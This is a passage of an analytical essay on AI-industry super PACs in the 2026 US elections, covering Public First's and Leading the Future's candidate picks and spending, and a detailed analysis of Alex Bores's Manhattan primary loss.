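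White had predicted that whichever side won would advertise its victories. She told NPR that one junior member of Congress would not have much effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Yet the network did not celebrate when Bores lost, although his contest had the clearest message about AI. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), a critic took its silence as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. The network may equally have kept quiet to avoid angering people.

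Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given the network $25 million and planned to give the same again, but they cancelled the second gift in the autumn. Marketplace reports that Brockman called the super PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI, and Bloomberg connects the decision to OpenAI employees' anger over the Bores race. The cancelled gift equalled two thirds of the network's spending on federal candidates. Losing it did not affect the 2026 races, because the network already had more money than it was using, but it leaves a smaller reserve for threatening anyone in 2028. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, also said through a spokesman that he would not give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

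Not all of the safe candidates have behaved like allies. The network spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million of support, called after his election for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". His position may still be compatible with the network's, which also favours federal rules if they are light and override state rules. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, sounded closer to the network's position when he stressed preserving American innovation.

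Hunt presented the results in terms of what the network could block. AI regulation, he said, "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so anyone serious about passing it would need a broad coalition. Opponents need only 41 senators to stop a bill, so a group trying to block strict rules needs much less goodwill than one trying to pass them. Leading the Future may need only safe incumbents who take its calls. Advocates of stricter rules who copied its slate would get the same kind of access but would need far more from it.

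## Public First's support for incumbents and favourites

Public First also announced in February 2026 that it would back 30 to 50 candidates across both parties. By July Brad Carson expected to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). In the end the network backed 17 candidates for Congress. Its super PACs spent more than half of their money on Alex Bores and most of the rest on other contested primaries. A separate project of the network's non-profit ran most of the advertising for politicians who were likely to win anyway, and some of it praised a senator who wasn't on the ballot.

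### How Public First picked its candidates

The network sent a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, it asked about transparency, children's safety, effects on workers, national security, whistleblower protection, and how to divide regulation between the federal and state governments. Public First wanted to find out where candidates stood and to make AI a normal campaign topic. Asking the questions could help make AI a campaign topic even if the answers were insincere, but it was less useful for finding allies, because a candidate who hopes for a million dollars of advertising will usually work out which answers the network wants.

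The network had a separate arm for each party, so it could talk to each party's voters in familiar terms. An advertisement quoted by the Los Angeles Times told Utah Republicans that Trump had said Representative Celeste Maloy "will never let you down". Chris Stewart, who leads the Republican arm, has always said that AI safeguards belong to neither party. At the network's launch he said, "This isn't a partisan issue" (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

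The network's opposition to preemption was conditional. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". The network could therefore support Republicans who wanted a single national standard.

Molly White's tracker, Citation Needed's *Public First*, counts $23.3 million of independent expenditures by the network's super PACs.

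| Spending | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| For Alex Bores | $13.2 million | 56% |
| For five Republicans who had never served in Congress, and against two of their rivals | $5.3 million | 23% |
| For three sitting Republican members (Celeste Maloy, Kevin Hern and Pete Ricketts) | $2.1 million | 9% |
| For Valerie Foushee | $1.6 million | 7% |
| For three other Democrats | $1.2 million | 5% |

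Apart from Bores's race, the super PACs spent more than twice as much on Republican contests as on Democratic ones. Only about a tenth of their money went to Republican incumbents, who most resemble the safe candidates Leading the Future preferred.

Public First itself says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit. Part of the difference is a $15 million project to support Republicans and $3 million it gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. Even if the network spent all of that, roughly $20 million remains unexplained. Some of it probably paid for policy advertising that did not ask people to vote for a candidate.

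### Advertisements for sitting Republicans

In February the network's first advertisements praised two Republican senators for their work on technology. In Tennessee, Public First Action promoted two of Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second bill would enact a national AI framework Trump called for in an order aimed at state AI laws. In Nebraska, Defending Our Values praised Pete Ricketts for wanting to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries.

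The network eventually spent $262,000 on Ricketts. He then faced a competitive race in November, and Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent, about 50 times as much. If Ricketts feels he owes his seat to advertising, he probably thinks of the crypto industry first. Public First could at most show him and his colleagues that somebody had noticed his position on chips.

Public First made a much larger attempt in July, with the $15 million project. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the project began with more than $7 million of advertising for Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and for Representative Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. The network planned to advertise over the following month for a dozen Republicans who had supported tighter controls on semiconductors and other sensitive technology. It also promised to support members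 who had worked to keep preemption out of the annual defence bill, and to pay for polls of conservatives' views on AI.

Hawley had won re-election in 2024 and would not face voters again until 2030, so advertising for him could not change a result in 2026. Its value depended entirely on how he and other politicians behaved afterwards. Public First had at least chosen him and the others for things they had already done, so their colleagues could see what the network rewards. They could draw no such lesson from Leading the Future's support for Democratic incumbents who said AI needed regulation. But supporting these Republicans didn't test Carson's promise that no official who backed safeguards would stand alone, because Leading the Future had aimed its one large attack at Bores and they did not need defending.

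Public First and Leading the Future supported the same candidate in two races. Both advertised for Donalds, and Public First's advertisements cited his apparent opposition to preemption. Donalds later signalled support for an AI bill of rights proposed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Public First's support may have encouraged him, but so may the governor or the voters, and the evidence doesn't show which did. In Oklahoma, Public First spent $808,000 on Kevin Hern, whom Leading the Future was also helping to win a Senate seat, so Hern had little reason to feel more indebted to one network than the other.

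### Republican primaries in Texas, Alabama and Florida

Most of the Republican arm's money went to newcomers. Retirements and a new map drawn by Texas Republicans had opened several House seats in the state, and Public First backed candidates for two of them. Before the March primary, Public First spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz, a congresswoman's brother running near San Antonio, and about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, running in eastern Harris County, which includes Houston, according to The Texas Tribune. By the end of the primaries, it had spent $1.5 million on De La Cruz and $646,000 on Mealer, plus $98,000 against Mealer's rival Briscoe Cain. De La Cruz and Mealer both won their nominations.

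Their views on AI were thin or mixed. De La Cruz's website included promises to support AI and crypto development, but also stronger export controls on chips and better security at AI labs, which Public First favours. Mealer wanted uniform national rules and offered to help write Trump's AI framework into law. The framework recommends that Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Mealer's position on preemption was therefore closer to Leading the Future's than to that of Public First's network, which was advertising for her.

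Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the AI super PACs' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits". Mealer does not fit that description very well. Public First may have judged her better than Cain in other ways, but her views on preemption were no reason to back her.

In July the network entered another two crowded Republican primaries, supporting Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. It saw both races as critical to keeping the Republican House majority, according to *Two House races take center stage* (Macias, 2026). It spent about $1.6 million on Singer's primary, slightly more than half supporting him and the rest opposing his rival Dan Franzese. Singer was never a safe candidate, because he had to win a contested primary and then a contested general election. He won the primary but lost the general election to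 the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported.

### Valerie Foushee in North Carolina

Public First spent about the same amount on Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. Her district, which includes Durham and Chapel Hill, is one of the safest in the country for Democrats, so the primary was the only real contest. Kamala Harris won 73 percent of the district's vote in 2024, and Foushee won 79 percent in November 2026.

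Foushee won that primary narrowly, with 49.2 percent of the vote to 48.2 for Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner. The difference was about 1,170 votes out of nearly 126,000, according to Ballotpedia's *North Carolina's 4th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Democratic primary)*. NDTV Profit also described the win as narrow, but Miller and colleagues wrote that Foushee "sailed" to victory. The margin was small enough for a recount, and Allam had said she would seek one before she conceded, as Zhu (2026) reported in *Allam concedes tight NC-04 Democratic primary to Foushee*. The North Carolina State Board of Elections certified the result three weeks later, according to its *State Board Certifies State and Local Primary Contests* (2026).

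There were signs that Foushee might be vulnerable. She had beaten Allam by only nine points when the seat was open in 2022. North Carolina's legislature then redrew the district, removing places that had supplied about 22 percent of Foushee's 2022 votes and about 5 percent of Allam's. Three weeks before the primary, Allam had raised slightly more money than Foushee. Ballotpedia found no polls, so there was little to correct the assumption that an incumbent in such a Democratic district was safe.

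Public First's money probably had its best chance of deciding the winner in this race. The group spent $1.6 million, about twice what Foushee's own campaign had raised by the end of March. If each added vote cost less than about $1,400, Foushee would have lost without that spending. Neyman estimated the cost per vote at $100 in an ordinary primary, and his late estimate for Manhattan was $700. The cost in Durham could have been higher, since some voters may have turned against Foushee because of who was paying, but it would have to be twice the Manhattan figure for the advertising not to have decided the result.

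The result's importance for AI policy is less clear. Ballotpedia quotes a local journalist's view that the two women's voting records "likely wouldn't differ dramatically". Allam campaigned against "corporate billionaire greed", so the industry could hardly have counted on her. Foushee had seniority and her post on the AI commission, and after the November election she promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal standards for generative AI. Those are real advantages, but the two candidates probably differed much less than a champion and an opponent would.

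The spending also had a downside. In *THIS CAMPAIGN WAS FOR EVERY PERSON WHO HAS NEVER SEEN THEMSELVES* (2026), the concession statement from Nida for Congress, Allam blamed "the AI lobby" and other super PACs for spending more than $2 million against her in the last two weeks. She did not distinguish between a network that wants strict rules and one that doesn't. Because Public First takes money from an AI company, progressives who dislike AI companies may see it as part of the industry.

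### Ten wins out of 17

By the end of June, Public First had entered 11 races, and CNBC found that every candidate it supported except Bores had won. After November its record had fallen to 10 out of 17, mainly because the June figure counted nominations and the November figure counts seats.

The June figure may still be some evidence that the money helped. If each of the 11 candidates had started with a 65 percent chance of nomination, we would expect about seven to win, and ten or more would win by luck about one time in 16. With a 75 percent chance each, we would expect about eight to win, and ten or more would win by luck one time in five. Public First's strategists may have picked candidates who were already gaining, which would make the higher starting chance more plausible.

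For seats in Congress, the calculation depends on each candidate's chance of winning both the primary and the general election. The division below is a guess based on the kinds of races the network entered.

| Type of candidate | Number | Assumed chance of winning the seat | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent or front-runner, such as Maloy or Hern | 5 | 85% | 4.25 |
| Candidate in a contested primary for a seat the party should hold, such as Foushee or Bores | 7 | 55% | 3.85 |
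| Candidate in doubt at both stages, such as Singer | 5 | 35% | 1.75 |
| All candidates | 17 | | 9.85 |

Ten wins is therefore about what the network could have expected without spending anything. Raising or lowering every candidate's chance of winning by ten percentage points changes the expected total by 1.7 wins, and luck alone would typically shift the actual total by about two. Leading the Future had a higher success rate, 85 to 90 percent compared with the network's 59 percent, because it backed more favourites.

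Public First did worse with Republicans than with Democrats, and several of its Republicans lost in November, according to UA.News. The national swing explains much of this. In North Carolina alone, three sitting Republicans lost districts that most forecasters had rated likely or safe for their party. Public First's newcomers were more vulnerable than most incumbents because several were running in seats that Republicans had recently redrawn or were trying to take from a Democrat. They also had no personal following in Congress, and the network gave them little help after the primaries.

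These nominations were worth less than nominations in safe seats, and Carrick Flynn's in Oregon would have been too. An advocacy group should expect a nomination won by a newcomer from the president's party in a midterm year to be worth even less, since that party usually loses seats.

### Allies with thin records on AI

Some people who want strict AI rules doubt that electing more vaguely sympathetic members helps. In an online discussion among AI safety advocates, one participant estimated that at least half of candidates are clearly bad and about 5 percent are clearly good, meaning people like Bores who have passed difficult legislation and plainly understand the issue. The participant suspected that supporting the remaining 45 percent indiscriminately would be worse than doing nothing, but admitted that the numbers were invented and the conclusion very uncertain.

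The argument depends on how easily a sympathetic legislator can do harm. Few possible AI laws would be useful, and a weak one could exhaust public demand for regulation. A well-known source of money attracts candidates who will repeat whatever its donors want to hear. Mediocre allies also compete with better ones for donations, staff and attention. Five committed legislators can change plans more quickly than 15 half-committed ones, because the larger group has to consult members who haven't done the work but take offence at being left out.

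Others in the discussion replied that a disappointing ally will mostly behave like whoever would otherwise have held the seat, so backing one wastes money but is not a disaster. A bill's sponsors also have to compromise to win the votes they lack. One participant thought that most of Congress would privately support a strong AI bill, but that the industry had influence with Trump and so could block it with just over a third of the Senate, enough to uphold a veto. The hardest votes to get would then be those of Republican senators, who risk their careers by crossing the president. On this view, the movement needs powerful incumbents to feel safe opposing the industry, even if AI is not their main interest.

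Fear of the industry may be part of the problem. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that after the industry's spending, policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry". But nobody has shown that a Republican changed a vote or sponsored a bill because Public First had advertised for him.

The two arguments also apply to different candidates. The warning about half-committed allies is most convincing for newcomers, because a group that helps one person win a nomination keeps somebody else from winning it, and has only promises to judge by. The case for reassurance is strongest for a senator such as Hawley or Cotton, who already has power and a record and was not about to lose the seat to a better candidate. Public First supported both kinds of candidate, but about $4.5 million of the $6.5 million its super PACs spent supporting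 Republicans went to the five newcomers, for whom the case for reassurance is weakest. Mealer is a good example of the risk of backing a newcomer.

### Keeping AI safety from becoming one party's cause

Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the Colorado legislator whom Public First also helped, are all Democrats, as are most of the politicians who have made AI safety a priority. Donors who give only to such politicians may lead Republicans to see AI rules as a Democratic project. That would make the rules harder to pass, since they are unlikely to get through the Senate without Republican votes.

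The public had not divided this way when Public First began. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found that worries about AI were not tied to one party, and cited a poll in which only 32 percent of Americans were confident about the technology. Republicans had also been useful allies in Congress. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to limit state AI laws through a budget bill, but the attempt failed in the Republican-controlled Senate. Rewarding the Republicans who resist preemption therefore protects an existing faction, which is easier than creating a new one.

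But helping a Republican win a competitive seat also helps decide who runs the House. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state AI laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". If Marques and Singer had saved the Republican majority, as Public First hoped, they would have kept Scalise in charge of the House's agenda, and two friendly newcomers could hardly have made up for that. Some donors also regard the Trump administration as a threat to American democracy and would not help its party hold Congress, whatever its candidates thought about AI.

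A group can avoid most of this problem by supporting Republicans in safe seats. Choosing between two Republicans there, or praising an incumbent who will win anyway, has almost no effect on which party controls the chamber. The members who benefit are also likely to keep their seats in a bad year for their party. On these grounds Maloy was a better choice than Singer. She holds a Utah seat and has at least a modest record, having introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

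A few million dollars is unlikely to keep the issue bipartisan. Dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against technology companies, for reasons that had little to do with Public First. Several of Public First's Republican recruits also lost, so the members it helped elect are more heavily Democratic than the candidates it backed.

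## The 2026 New York primary of Alex Bores

Public First's super PACs spent more on Alex Bores than on all their other candidates combined. He had already passed an AI safety law and was running for an open seat that several candidates could have won. Advocates of stricter AI rules will rarely have a better chance to see what happens when they back a proven ally in a close race.

### The RAISE Act and its sponsor

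Bores, a Democrat and former software engineer, represents part of Manhattan in the New York State Assembly. He was the lead sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The act requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a yearly plan for assessing and reducing safety risks, and to disclose serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue companies that fail to report or that make false statements.

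Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, writes that Bores and the bill's Senate sponsor originally wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. They cut both by 90 percent to bring the act closer to a California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and approved the final wording in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In a June 2025 poll that Janssen cites, 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill.

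The RAISE Act needed more than popularity to pass. Neyman explained in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* that a New York bill gets a vote only if legislative leaders allow it, and that large technology companies were spending heavily to stop this bill. A legislator who has built up goodwill with the leaders can occasionally use it on a bill he cares about, and Bores used his on the RAISE Act. Experts who had worked with him also told Neyman that he understood the technical details, which Neyman considered unusual among sponsors of AI bills.

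### The industry's first target

Bores entered the race on October 20, 2025, to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. The district has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the June primary would in effect decide who replaced him. Neyman expected Bores to say little about AI during the campaign because few voters cared much about it.

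In November, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Bores said the industry had committed at least $10 million to defeating him and wanted "to make an example of me", according to NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*.

The network ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a technology company whose products US immigration authorities use in deportations. Bores says he left in 2019 because of the company's immigration work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is a donor to Leading the Future. Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisements false and defamatory.

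Public First joined the race in February 2026 with $450,000 of support for Bores. By then Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future later told Janssen that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. The dates contradict this, although Bores's supporters later spent far more.

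### Two polls in March

In March each network gave a poll to a reporter to show that its side was doing well. Transformer published both in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. The last column of the table shows the June 23 result, from City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

| Candidate | Public First's poll | Leading the Future's poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
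| Micah Lasher, state assemblyman | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg, grandson of John F. Kennedy | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| George Conway, lawyer and critic of Donald Trump | 13% | 13% | 6% |

Carson said Bores was leading despite nearly $2 million in attack ads. But neither poll could show the ads' effect, because neither compared voters who had seen them with voters who had not. Many respondents were also undecided. The four candidates' shares add up to 70 percent in Public First's poll and 53 percent in Leading the Future's.

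A poll for Conway's campaign also put Bores at 11 percent, so Public First's figure for him may have been too high. Leading the Future's poll had a much larger error for Lasher, who was already a clear favourite in betting markets. Whichever poll is used as the starting point, Lasher gained more support than Bores between March and June.

### What each side spent

News reports give very different totals for the race, mainly because they were published at different times and both sides kept spending until the end. Six days before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported $7.6 million in spending against Bores and just over $10 million in spending for him by groups with Anthropic funding. The final figures for the two networks come from Molly White's count of federal filings, and those for the two smaller AI groups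 come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

| Group | Main backers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy, for Bores | Public First | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back, for Bores | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC, for Bores | AI workers and people connected to effective altruism | $2.5 million |
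| Think Big, against Bores | Leading the Future | $8.2 million |
| Super PAC for Lasher | Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | $10 million |

AI-linked groups spent about $27.2 million, including $19 million to support Bores. Campbell and Wuthmann found more than $39 million in total outside spending in federal records, which leaves about $2 million for other groups. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign.

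Bloomberg's money had nothing to do with AI, so it gets less attention than the AI networks' money. Lasher had worked for Bloomberg at City Hall, and PoliticsNY's *NY-12 Congress primary* (2026) reported Bloomberg's endorsement of him on March 12. In April, Neyman understood that Bloomberg would spend $5 million. The figure had reached $10 million by June 12, when RWDSU (2026), a retail workers' union that supported Bores, condemned the gift and called Bloomberg the largest single donor in the race.

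### How much it would have cost to close the gap

Lasher won by about four percentage points. Dickens noted that about 90,000 people had voted in each of the district's last three Democratic primaries. At that turnout, four points is about 3,600 votes. The real margin was larger if the publicity brought out more voters, but 3,600 is close enough for a rough calculation.

Another $1 million from Bores's supporters would have closed the 3,600-vote gap only if each added vote cost less than about $280, slightly below the $300 that Neyman assumed when Bores launched. Closing the gap would have cost $1.1 million at $300 a vote, or $2.5 million at the $700 Neyman estimated in April. Each voter who switched from Lasher to Bores would have narrowed the gap by two votes, so the cost could have been as little as half these amounts.

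These sums are small compared with the $19 million that the groups had already spent, but they don't show that a little more money would have won the race. On average, the groups must have spent far more than $300 for each vote they gained. At $300 per vote, $19 million would have gained Bores about 63,000 votes, twice as many as he received in total. Even at $700, it would have gained him 27,000, leaving only about 4,500 people who voted for him for any other reason.

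The March polls give a more realistic cost per vote. Bores rose from 20 percent in Public First's poll to 35 percent in June, a gain of about 13,500 votes. His outside supporters spent about $18.4 million in between. If their money caused the whole gain, each vote cost about $1,400. The figure falls to about $850 if he started at the 11 percent in Leading the Future's poll. At those rates, closing the gap would have cost another $3 million to $5 million, and probably more, since some undecided voters would have chosen Bores anyway.

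Neyman's launch-day estimate of $300 may still have been right, because it was for the next dollar in a race with much less money, and advertising becomes less effective as voters see more of it. But a group that had divided a $19 million budget by that figure would have expected a landslide.

### Why the money mostly cancelled out

Bores's $19 million faced $8.2 million of attacks and $10 million of support for Lasher. If each dollar was equally effective on both sides, Bores had an advantage of about $800,000. That is worth about 2,700 votes at $300 each and fewer than 1,000 at $850, so it would not have closed the gap at any of these prices. Sides and colleagues measured the effect of a lead in advertising, and neither candidate had much of a lead here.

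Neyman's 10 percent discount for hostile spending covered only a little of the opposing money. Leading the Future spent four times the $2 million he had expected, and he did not account for a billionaire supporting the favourite. It is hard to know how much of this money was a response to the support for Bores, since Leading the Future had promised $10 million before Public First spent anything, and Bloomberg was helping a former aide.

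Most of the support for Bores also came late. Transformer's tracker showed $5.5 million for him in early June, so more than 70 percent of the $19 million went out in the last few weeks. By Snyder's rule, in which a dollar's effect depends on how much a side has already spent, an extra $1 million in early June would have raised Bores's chance of winning by about four percentage points. By the end, another $1 million would have raised it by about one point. (Both figures assume that he had about a 30 percent chance and leave out his own campaign's spending.)

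Bores was nine points behind in the polls in April. In May every poll had the race within four points, and some had him ahead. His supporters then spent about $13.5 million more, and he lost to Lasher by four points. The late money may have stopped Lasher from pulling away as attacks increased, but it did not visibly improve Bores's position.

Spending earlier might have been better, but it probably would not have won over Lasher's most important supporters. Nadler endorsed Lasher on February 9, ten days before news of Public First's first spending, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Lasher had worked for both Nadler and Hochul, so they would probably have backed him however much Bores had raised.

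### Whether the attacks helped Bores

By the same arithmetic, Leading the Future's advertising could have decided the race. If every $2,300 of its $8.2 million reduced Bores's margin by one vote, the total reduction was about 3,600 votes, and the estimates so far put the cost per vote well below $2,300. But that calculation assumes the attacks didn't help him, and several people close to the race believe they helped him a lot.

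In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman said the attacks had raised Bores's chances. Journalists wanted to know why AI billionaires were spending millions to stop a state legislator, and their stories gave Bores favourable national coverage that congressional candidates almost never get. The attacks also led him to talk about AI much more. The progressive group Our Revolution presents the billionaires' campaign against him as a reason to support him in its endorsement, *Alex Bores for Congress in NY-12*.

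The attacks also drew money to Bores's side. Transformer credits the backlash with increasing AI safety groups' support for him. If Leading the Future had ignored him, he would have faced $8.2 million less in attacks but might also have had much less than the $19 million he had behind him.

Betting odds appear to support this account. On Kalshi, a prediction market, Bores had a 10 percent chance when Leading the Future entered in November and a 31 percent chance the day before the vote. Lasher's chance rose from 61 to 68 percent. The other candidates' combined chance fell from 29 percent to about 1, and Bores picked up about three quarters of that loss, more than a candidate in his position would normally expect. But he also had time to campaign and the support of several super PACs, so the odds don't isolate the effect of the attacks.

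Canvassers saw the attacks on Bores work with some voters and backfire with others. Smith writes in *Gears for political races* that the advertisements clearly swayed some people, including a woman who insisted that a full-page attack in a newspaper was an article. A friend of his met a voter who had ruled Bores out over Palantir and his support from Anthropic, but began leaning towards him after a ten-minute explanation. The same friend had more success telling people that one of Trump's biggest donors was funding the attacks, and about half a dozen voters more or less decided on the spot.

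These are only a few conversations that Bores's own volunteers chose to describe, but they suggest that the attacks hurt him with voters who saw only the advertisements and helped him with voters who learned who had paid for them. If so, much of the benefit depended on unusually heavy news coverage, which an ordinary candidate outside New York couldn't count on.

### What a win would have added

Lasher, who took the seat, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He also supports a national halt to building data centers, limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance, and national wage insurance. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores, the act's main author, but did not oppose Lasher.

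Lasher and Bores had different priorities on AI, although Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Bores wanted mandatory reporting and independent safety testing for the most advanced models, and government plans for an AI catastrophe, possibly including a way to shut development down. He also proposed taxing the use of AI and taking public stakes in AI companies so that workers who lose their jobs would share the gains (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026). Lasher's commitments deal mostly with data centers, jobs and civil rights. A ban on new data centers might hurt AI companies more than safety testing would, but it isn't aimed at the catastrophic risks that worry most of Bores's donors.

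The larger difference was in how much work each man would have done. Neyman thought Bores might be the only member of Congress to make AI safety his priority. He saw three ways for such a member to matter:

- adding money for AI safety to the federal budget, which is so large that one member could plausibly get $1 billion included;
- improving the details of AI bills that other people write;
- sponsoring a major safety law if politics became more favourable, perhaps under a new president in 2029.

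Neyman also thought that if Bores won, he would have about a 4 percent chance of later becoming a senator and the same chance of getting a cabinet post.

A friendly colleague would probably vote for a good AI bill but is less likely to do what Bores did in Albany and use his influence to get it a vote. The value of that difference is a matter of judgement, but on the invented scale used earlier, where a champion scores 10 and the likely alternative 2, Lasher might score 5 or 6. Each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning would then be worth about half as much as against an indifferent opponent. Neyman's estimate that electing Bores would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 5,000 would need a similar cut.

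Spending $19 million may still have been reasonable. Much of its intended value was in what other politicians would learn if Bores won, and that did not depend on Lasher's views. But if the only aim had been a better vote on AI from one House seat, the money would have been better spent on a primary between a champion and an opponent of AI rules.

### A warning to other politicians

Before the vote, Bores's supporters often said his defeat would frighten other politicians. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for the campaign, told Janssen that the industry wanted members of Congress to expect "complete political destruction" if they tried to regulate it. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that future politicians would be less likely to pass AI rules if he lost. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that a win would show the spending "can be withstood". These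 were good arguments for raising money, but they made it harder for the same people to claim afterwards that a loss meant little.

Neyman thought Leading the Future's main purpose was to take credit for the likely defeat of an underdog, as Fairshake had done with Katie Porter. In April he reported that friends in AI policy in Washington believed the strategy was already working. He also predicted that politicians would learn very different lessons from a 1-point win and a 1-point loss, even though the two results would be nearly the same evidence of the network's strength. One of his readers suggested asking prominent columnists to explain that the attacks had helped Bores, so that politicians would not draw the wrong conclusion.

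Leading the Future did not claim credit for Bores's defeat. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, issued only a general statement about wanting a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". This weakened the warning to other politicians, as did Lasher's support for the RAISE Act. A politician studying the race closely would have seen that the act's lead sponsor had lost to a co-sponsor with better endorsements.

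Most politicians don't study races that closely, and some probably learned only that Bores had challenged the industry and lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Because Bores lost, it can't make that claim about him, even if he did well for an underdog.

### A near miss

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, drew the opposite lesson. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic. It cited Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and won his race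 the same day.

A single-digit poll early in the race was weak evidence of a candidate's chances, because few voters had heard of most of the candidates. Lasher, who won, was at 6 percent in one March poll. Bores also had $19 million of support, which very few state legislators could expect, so his close result doesn't show that a candidate can run against the AI industry without help and nearly win.

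The race gives some support to Carson's promise that politicians who back AI safeguards will not stand alone. The industry attacked Bores, and his defenders spent more than twice as much as the attackers. A congresswoman deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill could reasonably find that reassuring, but Bores still lost, and his defenders may not be able to do the same for ten politicians at once.

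Transformer concluded that AI was "not currently a winning issue" but that opposing the industry might not be catastrophic either. The first claim is hard to establish from one primary in which the favourite also had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and Bloomberg. Rogelberg does cite a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39. If voters elsewhere feel the same way, they will mostly choose candidates for other reasons.

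### AI money as a liability

In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, that they would have no influence over how he protected children, jobs and the environment. He evidently thought his voters would like hearing this about both. If he was right, Bores's allies may have hurt him by accepting money from people connected to the industry he wanted to regulate.

Leading the Future encouraged that suspicion by attacking Bores for the support he received from rival super PACs. A reader of Transformer's article on the defeat commented that Bores would have had more credibility if he "wasn't taking millions from Anthropic". The money went to independent groups, not to Bores, and Anthropic had barred the use of its own donation in federal elections, but few voters would follow those distinctions. Direct donations to his campaign also came largely from outside the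 district. City & State (2026) found in February that almost half of this money came from California and that Berkeley alone supplied slightly more than Manhattan.

If the AI money behind Bores led 2 percent of voters, about 1,800 people, to choose Lasher instead, that alone would account for the margin. No poll in the coverage of the race measured this, so nobody knows whether it happened. Lasher won with $10 million in support from a billionaire, which suggests that any penalty was for money from AI companies rather than outside money in general.

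The objection is to where Public First's money comes from, so spending it more cleverly would not have avoided the problem. But without that money, Bores would have had less than $6 million in outside support against $18 million for his opponents' side, and much of his remaining support came from an Anthropic investor and people who work in AI. A candidate in his position could turn down AI money in public and still benefit from it.

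## Four November 2026 races: Wiener, Rutinel, Gomez and Flint

After Bores lost in June, two other sponsors of state AI laws were still running for Congress with Public First's help. Scott Wiener was seeking a safe Democratic seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel was seeking a Colorado seat that was among the most evenly divided in the country. In October a new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, began advertising against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, including Jimmy Gomez, who held a safe Democratic seat in Los Angeles, and Aaron Flint, who was running for a competitive seat in Montana. Wiener and Rutinel won, and Gomez and Flint lost. Supporters of stricter AI rules got the result they wanted in all four races, but three of those results had strong explanations unrelated to AI money.

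### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

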